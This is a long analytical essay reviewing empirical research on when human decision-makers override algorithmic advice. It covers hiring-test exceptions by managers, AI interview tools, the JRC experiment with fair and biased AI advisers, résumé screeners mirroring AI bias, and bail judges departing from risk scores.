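The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure at a location that had just started testing with the change over the same period at locations that had not. Their data covered 265,648 hires at 127 locations. After they allowed for local unemployment, changes at each firm and existing trends at each location, testing raised tenure by just over 25%. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the US research organisation NBER, gives a lower figure of about 15%, which comes from an early version of the paper that NBER published.

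A simple before-and-after comparison would have been badly misleading. Among workers who had left, those hired before testing had stayed 252 days on average, and those hired afterwards had stayed 116. The gap arose mainly because people hired earlier had had more time to complete long stays.

The 25% gain comes from comparing managers who had the test with managers who did not. Managers made the choice in both cases, so the gain doesn't show whether they would have done even better by always following the test.

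### How to count overrides that nobody recorded

The researchers had no log of overrides, so they inferred them from who applied and who got the job. They put applicants in the same pool if one manager was considering them for the same location in the same month. A manager made an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired.

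Each pair of a lower-rated person hired and a higher-rated person passed over counts as one violation. The exception rate is:

(yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ the maximum possible number of violations

The maximum occurs when the manager fills the jobs with reds first, then yellows, then greens. With 5 greens, 5 yellows and 4 jobs, for example, the manager would hire 4 yellows and pass over all 5 greens with each hire, so the maximum is 20.

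| People hired | Greens passed over | Violations | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 greens | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 greens, 1 yellow | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 greens, 2 yellows | 3 | 6 | 30% |
| 1 green, 3 yellows | 4 | 12 | 60% |
| 4 yellows | 5 | 20 | 100% |

The exception rate differs from an override rate. Hiring a second yellow applicant triples the exception rate, because each extra yellow hired also leaves out another green applicant. A manager who ignored the test and picked four people at random from this pool would average 33%, so a rate well below 100% can still mean that the test had no influence.

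The average exception rate across the 3,698 real pools was 22%. Most managers paid some attention to the test, since 86% of workers came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. But exception rates varied between managers, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

### Private information or poor judgment?

A manager might hire a yellow over a green because the interview revealed something the test missed, or because of a prejudice or a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues describe the choice with an equation:

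U = (1 − k)a + kb

U is how attractive an applicant is to the manager, a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby. The weight k runs from 0, for a manager who wants only what the firm wants, to 1, for one who gives the firm's interests no weight. Honest errors, such as overconfidence about reading people in interviews, also count towards k. The manager cannot observe the applicant's value directly but gets private clues of varying quality.

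Managers make more exceptions if they have better private information or if k is higher. Better information leads an unbiased manager to better hires, whereas a higher k leads to worse ones. So if managers made exceptions only because of private information, those who made more exceptions would get equal or better hires from similar applicant pools.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location whose pools had similar numbers of applicants and similar shares of each colour rating. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% shorter tenure, or about six days for a worker who would otherwise have stayed the median 99 days. They estimate that a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one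 staffed by managers at the 90th.

The pattern was similar across locations. Testing raised tenure by just over 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at one whose rate was one standard deviation higher.

The result depends somewhat on how exceptions are counted. Hoffman and colleagues also scored managers by giving them two points for each green they hired, one for each yellow and none for each red, then comparing the total with the score expected from random hiring. On this measure, with full controls, the drop in tenure shrank from 6% to about 1.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. Two other measures gave drops of 6% and 7%.

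No firm in the study let the test decide alone, and the main comparison is between managers. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) therefore reads too much into the study in describing it as showing that managers who overrode the test hired people with shorter tenures than the people the algorithm would have selected.

Suppose that always following the test would give an average tenure of 100 days. One manager makes few exceptions and averages 112 days, and another makes many and averages 105. The second manager is probably biased or mistaken about some applicants, but both do better than the test alone, so the firm would lose by forbidding exceptions. In the paper's own model, too, discretion is worth keeping if a manager's information is good enough to outweigh the bias.

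### Comparing exceptions with the people they displaced

Hoffman and colleagues ran a second test that measures more directly whether the exceptions were right. Some greens whom a manager passed over in one month started work in a later month. The researchers compared their tenure with that of the yellows the manager had hired first from the same pool. If the manager had good private reasons for preferring those yellows, the yellows should have stayed longer.

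The passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence against hiring reds is stronger. Greens and yellows whom managers had passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red.

This test has a selective-labels problem because it covers only the passed-over applicants who eventually got a job, and a manager who later hires one of them may have seen something promising in that person. If a manager passes over ten greens and later hires the best two, those two will make the original decision look worse than it was, since we can't observe how long the other eight would have stayed.

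Alternatively, the greens may not have been available the first time, perhaps because they were still in another job. Hoffman and colleagues reply that workers who started after a longer delay were no better or worse than others.

### Were the managers looking for something else?

Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. Greater speed could have justified hiring people likely to leave early, even though tenure mattered to these firms. The estimated effect on output per hour was slightly negative, and the researchers could rule out all but a tiny benefit. The data came from six of the firms and covered about a quarter of all hires. They are good evidence about speed, but they include only workers who completed training and don't measure qualities such as accuracy or politeness.

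Managers may also have been responding to their employers' targets. Someone at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always had targets for filling vacancies, such as having 20 people ready to start on 1 March. A manager with such a target might hire a yellow who could start on Monday over a green who needed three weeks. In the model this would count towards k, because it makes the workforce less stable. But the firm created the pressure, so changing the target might work better than restricting the manager.

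### False exceptions and weak pools

The most serious weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. Suppose that, in the pool of 5 greens and 5 yellows, the manager offers jobs to all 5 greens, 2 decline, and the fourth job goes to a yellow. The manager has followed the test exactly, but the formula gives an exception rate of 10%.

False exceptions could produce the main result without any bad judgment by managers. If greens often decline a manager's offers, perhaps because the manager is slow to phone people back, the manager will end up with more yellows. Greens tend to stay longer than yellows, so average tenure will be shorter.

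Hoffman and colleagues average each manager's rate over all of that manager's pools, of which there are 18 on average, so occasional refusals of job offers should even out. They also control for local unemployment, which affects how many other offers green applicants receive. The result holds when they repeat the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which account for 84% of hires.

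These replies reduce the problem but don't fully remove it. The pool in the example has more greens than jobs and would pass the last check. Averaging doesn't correct for a manager who is slow every month. A record of offers would resolve the problem, but the testing company had one for only a few firms and a small share of applicants.

The researchers may also have attributed some exceptions to the wrong person. They assigned any applicant who dealt with several managers to the one with the most contacts. At one firm, the human resources manager typically endorsed a candidate and someone in operations made the final decision.

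One manager's greens might be weaker than another's in ways the colours don't capture, so that hiring yellows was sensible and tenure was short anyway. Comparing managers at the same location removes differences between locations, and averaging over many pools removes bad luck in a single month. The objection therefore holds only if some managers consistently got weaker greens than colleagues at the same location with similar-looking pools. This could happen if, for example, one manager always recruited for the night shift, but it seems less likely than refused offers to explain the whole pattern.

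Hoffman and colleagues found that greens stayed longer than yellows, and yellows longer than reds, at locations with both high and low exception rates. This is evidence against the concern that the test might work badly at unpleasant workplaces because greens have better options and soon leave.

The study also cannot show whether exceptions harmed women, older people or ethnic minorities, because the researchers had no data on sex, age or race. The paper uses "bias" to mean any departure from the firm's interests. Two managers could have the same exception rate while one used exceptions to hire friends and the other to reject older applicants. An audit of the test alone, like the one New York City requires for some hiring software, would not detect either practice.

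### What about managers who override well?

Exceptions can turn out worse on average even if some managers make good ones. Suppose the people eight managers hire as exceptions stay 10% less time than the people they displaced, and those hired by two other managers stay 15% longer. If all ten managers make the same number of exceptions, the average stay is 5% shorter, but banning exceptions would also stop the two managers who make good ones.

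Hoffman has since said in *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, that the pattern was "not uniform across all managers". He recommends guiding managers' judgment rather than replacing it entirely. The paper suggests giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out and tying pay more closely to performance, and warns that restricting discretion could demoralise them.

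It would be difficult to identify the managers who overrule the test well. After testing began, each manager made about 205 hires on average. If 60 of these were exceptions, chance alone could easily produce a 40-day gap in average tenure between them and the other hires. The average completed stay in this workforce was under four months. A firm would need several years of data unless managers differed greatly in skill. It could learn faster if managers recorded their reasons, because it could then pool exceptions made for the same reason, such as previous experience.

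The setting also favoured the test. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their mistakes. The suppliers on Credit2B, whose discretion reduced late payments, by contrast dealt with their customers regularly. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that this and other field studies do not show that less human discretion is always better.

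### Recruiters and newer AI assessments

In an experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. Twelve months later, the researchers checked the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

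The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a recruiter's view of the first answer affected the scores for later ones. An auditor could look for both patterns in any firm's interview records without knowing who turned out to be a good worker.

The LinkedIn data partly avoid the problem of selective labels, because they include people whom the recruiters would have rejected. But they measure whether other employers wanted someone, not how well the person worked. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so some of those employers may have relied on it too.

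Aka and colleagues tested whether recruiters choose better when they have an AI assessment. They randomly divided 1,108 applicants who had completed an AI-led interview between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and an automated score for how well it matched the job. The other group also saw a report on the skills the applicant had shown in the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had picked them.

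Of the applicants recruiters chose with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Recruiters with the report picked people with lower résumé scores but stronger demonstrated skills, in effect overruling one automated score because they had better evidence from another.

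A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, found a similar gain that was less statistically certain. About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Neither experiment measured how people performed once hired. Two of the researchers had ties to micro1, the recruitment platform that built the system.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did track applicants after they were hired. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to interviews with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent, which suggests that some bad hiring decisions come from inconsistent interviewing rather than from how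 recruiters weigh what they learn.

These studies differ on whether people or software treat women better. Avery and colleagues found that the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters instead corrected the software. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies there from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could examine the list or skip it and search the database. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, which gives an impact ratio when men are favoured.

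| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who examined the list, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters decided when to skip the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of job. The evidence that recruiters corrected the software is stronger because it compares results within the same vacancies. Where recruiters examined the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters' own searches afterwards had a ratio of 0.88.

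The ratios compare all the women and men in the CV database, not just those qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired. The figures therefore show that the recruiters contacted women and men at more similar rates, but not whether they chose better candidates.

The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender during the study, but they could in earlier years. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its preference for men from that period. If so, the recruiters were partly correcting their own past decisions.

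## An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers overseeing AI advice

Jobindex's recruiters contacted women and men at more similar rates than its software recommended them, but nobody knows whom those recruiters would have chosen without seeing the software's list. Finding out requires an experiment that gives advice to some people and withholds it from others. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one in 2023 with hiring and lending professionals, and knowingly gave some of them biased advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

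### Sums, loans and twelve pairs of applicants

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and completed 61 sets on average. They then played a "trust game", in which a loan of 100 points would grow to 300 and they could choose how much to repay. On average, they chose to repay 108 points. Every 100 points was worth €4.30.

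The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would be good at sums and who would repay. Every model used age, education, income and an "interview" score based on a few questions about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The team had first tried software for correcting bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so it removed both. Accuracy fell from just over 91% to 84.5%. The generic models strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

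That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each fact about an applicant on a five-step scale from "−−" to "++" and added an overall grade. The researchers paid recruiters according to how many sums one of their hires got right, and bankers according to how much one of their borrowers repaid.

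Before choosing, the recruiters and bankers stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. The researchers also told those who had an AI whether it used gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

### Advice that people mostly ignored

Participants who ignored the AI completely would have picked the applicant it recommended about half the time. When the applicants' overall grades differed by two levels, the widest gap in the experiment, participants picked the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

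Ignoring the advice cost them money:

| | Average repayment (points) | Average correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Deciders with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Deciders with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The models' lead may be exaggerated. The researchers trained them on the same 528 people whom they later graded and kept none aside for a final test, so the models may have partly memorised the answers.

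*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, attributes the result to *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Indifference would explain the result about as well. Participants who decided without AI did no better than random choice, and the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices. Someone who picks almost at random will disagree with any adviser nearly half the time, even without disliking the adviser. Participants also had little money to gain from the advice, since always following the generic AI would have earned a typical recruiter about 84 cents more and a typical banker about 43 cents more.

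### How the advice changed who was chosen

Without AI, deciders chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. An applicant's gender mattered almost as much as the AI's strongest recommendation did. Both male and female deciders favoured women. Deciders also favoured German applicants, but this bias was weaker and came mainly from German deciders.

The gender gap disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a gap against women, according to the shorter paper. The full report shows this reversal among male deciders and a weaker effect among female ones. People mostly ignored the advice, but the original bias was only about four percentage points, so a small influence was enough to reverse it.

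The generic AI also made deciders less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not change how likely they were to choose Italians. German deciders who used it were as biased against Italians as those who had no AI.

The fair AI brought women and men closer to equal treatment, but the people chosen with its help were no better at sums and repaid no more. It was "fair" only in that it could not see gender or nationality. Such a model can still disadvantage women, for example by using income if women earn less, so an auditor should check whom it recommends as well as what data it uses.

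### What deciders said and what they did

When asked, 51% of deciders said they preferred male applicants, and only 17% said gender was irrelevant. Yet deciders without AI favoured women in their choices. The contradiction was sharpest among recruiters, whose answers clearly favoured men. Bankers' answers leaned towards women, but their choices showed no gender bias.

The way the researchers asked about gender may be part of the explanation. Anyone who gave gender even low importance then had to say which gender they favoured, and deciders rated it the least important characteristic overall. A mild preference for men could easily be outweighed by something else, such as a wish not to look sexist when comparing a real man with a real woman. Stated preferences about nationality, age and income predicted what people did more accurately.

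The participants' other descriptions of themselves were also unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. The researchers had warned users of the generic AI about it, but these users rated it as fair as users of the fair AI rated theirs. An auditor who interviews staff about their attitudes may therefore learn little about how they decide, and would do better to compare their decisions.

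The researchers also tested whether a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, a danger the economist T. A. Khan has raised. Suppose a woman would score 7 in a job and a man 6, and an employer will hire a woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. An accurate AI would show that she is only 1 point better, so the employer would hire the man. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her.

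They found no sign of this. Deciders' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI. But this was a weak test, because people mostly ignored the AI, so it couldn't do much to improve their judgment.

The same result is evidence against selective adherence. If deciders had followed advice mainly when it matched their preferences, the generic AI should have affected those who said they preferred men more than it affected others. However, the generic AI did affect male deciders more than female ones, so the evidence is mixed.

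### Why a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions

Suppose an AI gives advice on many pairs, each with one man and one woman. A fair model recommends the man in 50% of pairs and a biased one in 80%. If people are equally likely to follow the advice whoever it favours, they will choose men at these rates:

| How often people follow the advice | Men chosen with the fair model | Men chosen with the biased model |
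|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 53% |
| 75% | 50% | 65% |
| 95% | 50% | 77% |

At 55%, people ignore enough advice to remove most of the model's bias, but they would ignore good advice just as readily. At 95%, almost all of the bias gets through human review.

With the fair model, the risk is that people override its recommendations unevenly, as in the earlier example of 2,000 loan applicants. If people follow the model 60% of the time when it recommends the man and 50% of the time when it recommends the woman, they choose men in 55% of pairs.

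Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call for "oversight of the overriding", meaning that someone should regularly review decisions to depart from the AI. This is sensible, and it matters for the EU's AI Act, which relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. But EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the JRC team, goes too far when it says that people ignored the AI in line with their discriminatory preferences, because those preferences had about as much influence on people who received no AI advice.

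The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Several wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewing overrides could provide both, but if the employer's policy is discriminatory, a reviewer who checks only for compliance with it will approve discriminatory decisions.

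### How far the results apply to real offices

Employers rarely hire people to add up numbers, and even more rarely choose them by age, income and nationality. A decider could reasonably doubt that such facts predict skill at arithmetic, and so doubt the AI. The professionals who were interviewed questioned whether software could grade an interview at all. They might trust a system more if it had read a detailed CV or years of bank records.

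The recruiters and bankers were also better informed than most real overseers. About a third of the professionals who began the survey failed questions about how the experiment worked, and the researchers excluded them. Employers that buy hiring software are also rarely told that the software discriminates.

So the 55% figure probably doesn't apply to other workplaces. The finding about the fair AI is likely to hold more widely, because it requires only that people have their own preferences and some freedom to act on them.

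### Résumé screeners who copied the AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington found nearly the opposite in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States. Each person screened résumés for four vacancies, either in high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or in low-status ones such as usher.

Each vacancy had five résumés. Two were from white men and two were from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview.

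They saw no AI advice for the first vacancy. For the others, a simulated AI recommended the two groups equally, leaned towards one of them, or recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. Some of the moderate leans matched biases that the researchers had measured in real language models, and the rest were mirror images of those. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people picked more white candidates |
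|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate lean towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate lean against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% |
| No white men | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people reproduced it almost exactly. The pattern was broadly similar for low-status jobs, though some of the differences there could have been due to chance.

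Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". That seems generous to the participants, who still followed the AI 90% of the time when it recommended only white men for high-status jobs.

The people who resisted the AI's bias were those who said its advice was unimportant to them, and they resisted only when the bias matched a familiar stereotype. When the extreme AI recommended white men for high-status jobs or other men for low-status ones, their choices changed by 4% on average. When it did the reverse, their choices changed by 49%. Reviewers watching for a well-known prejudice may therefore miss bias that doesn't fit it.

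Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how closely people link, for instance, race and status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. Taking the test first seemed to make their choices about 13% less stereotypical. This result is promising but uncertain, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their decisions.

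Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't address this problem. The experiment supports that view, but it has limitations. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and they earned $8.65 however well they chose. The researchers discarded about a third of the screening rounds, some because people picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the AI's recommendations.

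The four main candidates were equally good, so participants who followed a biased AI treated one group unfairly without having to pass over a better candidate. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have rejected a stronger applicant on an AI's advice.

### Why one group resisted and the other conformed

The equal résumés probably explain a lot of the difference between the two studies. Once participants had ruled out the unqualified man, they only had to decide which of four similar candidates to leave out. If the AI had recommended two of them, participants could easily decide by dropping one of the other two. The applicants in the JRC study differed in age, education and income, and the deciders in that study had just stated which of these they cared about, so they had their own reasons to prefer someone before they saw any advice.

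The advice was milder in the JRC experiment because the researchers left out pairs whose grades were more than two levels apart, so deciders never saw the AI's most clear-cut recommendations. The Washington AI either recommended a candidate or did not.

Workload may matter too. A JRC decider compared two short columns of facts, while a Washington participant had less than a minute for each résumé and could save time by trusting the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures when they also had to correct each error they flagged.

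In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, so the JRC professionals' doubts about software may also have contributed to their resistance. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, which suggests that the JRC's payment by results was not the main reason for that resistance.

The JRC warned people about the biased AI, while the Washington team hid the purpose of its study. The warning doesn't seem to explain the studies' different results, because the JRC's deciders were just as reluctant to follow the AI they had been told was fair. At most, the talk of discrimination may have made them wary of both.

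No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain. Still, a recruiter with 200 similar CVs and an afternoon to read them is more like the Washington participants, and most of the bias in that recruiter's shortlist will probably come from the software. A loan officer with a detailed file and firm opinions about borrowers is more like the JRC's deciders, so even a fair model may make little difference, and an auditor should spend more time on the officer's overrides.

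## Bail judges who departed from a risk score

Bail decisions have the same selective-labels problem as hiring, because nobody finds out whether a defendant held in jail until trial would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) estimates these missing outcomes and concludes that 90% of the judges studied did worse than a risk score when they overrode it. The 2023 working paper has the same main results and gives the figures in detail.

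### The score and the overrides

The study covers a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges there made the first bail decision in 37,855 cases. By law they could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new offence before the case ends.

Before the city had a score, judges relied on the police affidavit, a subjective judgment of risk and a questionnaire that many defendants left blank, according to a 2022 draft of the study. The score adds up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. Each defendant gets one rating from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of cases get a recommendation to detain because the defendant's rating for a new arrest is 6. The rest get a recommendation to release,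 often with regular check-ins.

Judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. They worked from a written report that contained the ratings and some facts the score ignores, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone. The researchers had the same reports, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

Angelova and colleagues counted an override whenever the score's recommendation differed from whether the defendant was actually released at some point before trial. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Whether a decision counts as an override depends partly on whether the defendant can afford bail. If a judge sets the same bail for two people and only one can pay, the researchers count one release and one detention. This can affect many cases, because judges set money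 bail in about 47% of them, although the score never recommends it.

The court released 83% of defendants, so it knows how most people behaved. But a little over half of the overrides kept somebody in jail against the recommendation, and nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. An auditor learns almost nothing here by assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail, because the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

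Looking only at the lenient overrides doesn't work either. People whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to misbehave than those released in line with it, which is expected because the score had rated the first group as riskier. A judge who wants to release more people will produce this gap even if they agree with the score about who is most dangerous.

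### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The court sat day and night, and judges rotated through the shifts. Which judge a defendant got therefore depended mainly on when the police made the arrest. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment*: nobody drew lots, but the result is much the same. It means that differences between judges' results come from the judges rather than from their caseloads. Angelova and colleagues used this in five steps:

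1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, work out what share of them the judge released, and what share of those released misbehaved.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is missing at that point, so the line gives the misconduct rate if everyone with those scores had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-off scores, to find how the algorithm would have done at any release rate from about 70% to 100%.
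5. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's, at that judge's own release rate. A positive answer means that the judge did worse.

The last step separates skill from leniency. Judges who override the score only because they prefer to release more or fewer people will get a difference of zero.

Suppose Judge A and Judge B each get 1,000 defendants at random, 800 with low scores and 200 with high scores. Each judge releases 800 people.

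| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers released | 720 | 640 |
| Misconduct among them | 72 (10%) | 56 (8.75%) |
| High scorers released | 80 | 160 |
| Misconduct among them | 8 (10%) | 64 (40%) |
| Total misconduct | 80 | 120 |

Judge B released 80% of the low scorers, and 8.75% of those people misbehaved. Judge A released 90%, and 10% misbehaved. If this trend is linear, the misconduct rate would reach 11.25% when all low scorers are released. An algorithm that released all 800 low scorers and nobody else would therefore have had about 90 cases of misconduct. Judge A had 10 fewer, and Judge B had 30 more.

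With the estimate of 90, an auditor can also grade the harsh overrides. Judge A kept 80 low scorers in jail, of whom about 18 would have misbehaved (90 − 72), and in their place released 80 high scorers, of whom only 8 misbehaved. Judge B kept 160 low scorers in jail, of whom about 34 would have misbehaved, and released 160 high scorers, of whom 64 misbehaved. These totals are enough to compare the judges, even though nobody can tell which detained people would have misbehaved.

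A line through two points is very fragile, of course. The real study had 62.

### Most judges did worse than the score

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the judges' own release rates. This is a large difference, since the average misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and it amounts to about 300 offences and missed court dates a year.

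The study estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. Most judges' overrides were therefore probably no better than chance, but this is not firmly established.

The researchers also estimate that if the court had released everyone, 14.7% would have misbehaved, compared with 15.9% of the people judges chose to release. Releasing everyone would still have led to more crimes and missed court dates, because more people would have been free. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants misbehaved, and about 15 would have if all 100 had gone free. The case for releasing everyone therefore has to rest on the benefits to the roughly 1,950 extra people who would go free each year,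 which the researchers value at $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

The differences between judges partly persisted over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier half suggested that a judge was one percentage point worse than the algorithm, the judge was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. Even so, the results for individual judges were too noisy to identify reliably who belonged to the best 10%. A court could use this method to check whether it has a problem or whether training has helped, but it would be unfair to discipline a particular judge based on the results.

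### What the better judges did differently

To compare good judges with bad ones, the researchers put a judge in the weaker group if, given the data, the judge was at least 90% likely to have done worse than the algorithm. They put everyone else in the better group, which therefore probably includes some weak judges. On average, though, the better group's misconduct rates were 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's were 3.5 points above.

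The two groups overrode the score about equally often, so an auditor who looked only at override rates would have missed the difference. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the better group. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

Both groups also used the facts behind the score in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, then compared the judges' actual decisions with the predicted ones. The better judges outperformed their predicted decisions, which suggests they made good use of private information. The weaker judges would have done better by following the decisions the model predicted for them.

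The reports suggest where the weaker judges went wrong. They were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge predicted misconduct better. They also set money bail more often, and performed particularly badly in those cases. The better judges used supervision and conditions such as addiction treatment more often.

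In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford when deciding on money bail, and less to race. This fits the court records, but the survey was small, and the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment gave unreliable accounts of their own decisions.

### How far the assumptions hold

The method depends on judges having comparable caseloads, and there is good evidence that they did. Within shifts, judges' caseloads were similar on every characteristic in the data. The adjustment for shifts assumes that a judge who is lenient by day is similarly lenient at night, but the results were similar without it.

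Extending the line is riskier, because some defendants may be so alarming that no judge would release them. The further the line has to go, the more those defendants matter. If the most lenient judge releases 97% of defendants and 14% of those released misbehave, the misbehavior rate for all defendants must be between 13.6% and 16.6%, even with no information about the other 3%. If that judge released only 60% and the same share misbehaved, the range would be from 8.4% to 48.4%. The city had many lenient judges, and at the lower scores at least one usually released everybody. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

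The analysis also depends on the less obvious assumption that judges affect misconduct only by choosing whom to release. The better judges also ordered more treatment and supervision. If these prevented some misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from helping people after release rather than predicting who was safe. That would still be good judging, but teaching other judges to make better predictions would not reproduce that part of the advantage.

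The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing different aims, such as accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violence. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Is misconduct all that judges should weigh?

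The law settled this question in this city, but anyone designing a bail system has to answer it. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not how much bail or detention would change that. For two defendants with the same score, requiring bail might prevent one from committing a crime and make no difference to the other, who would commit one either way.

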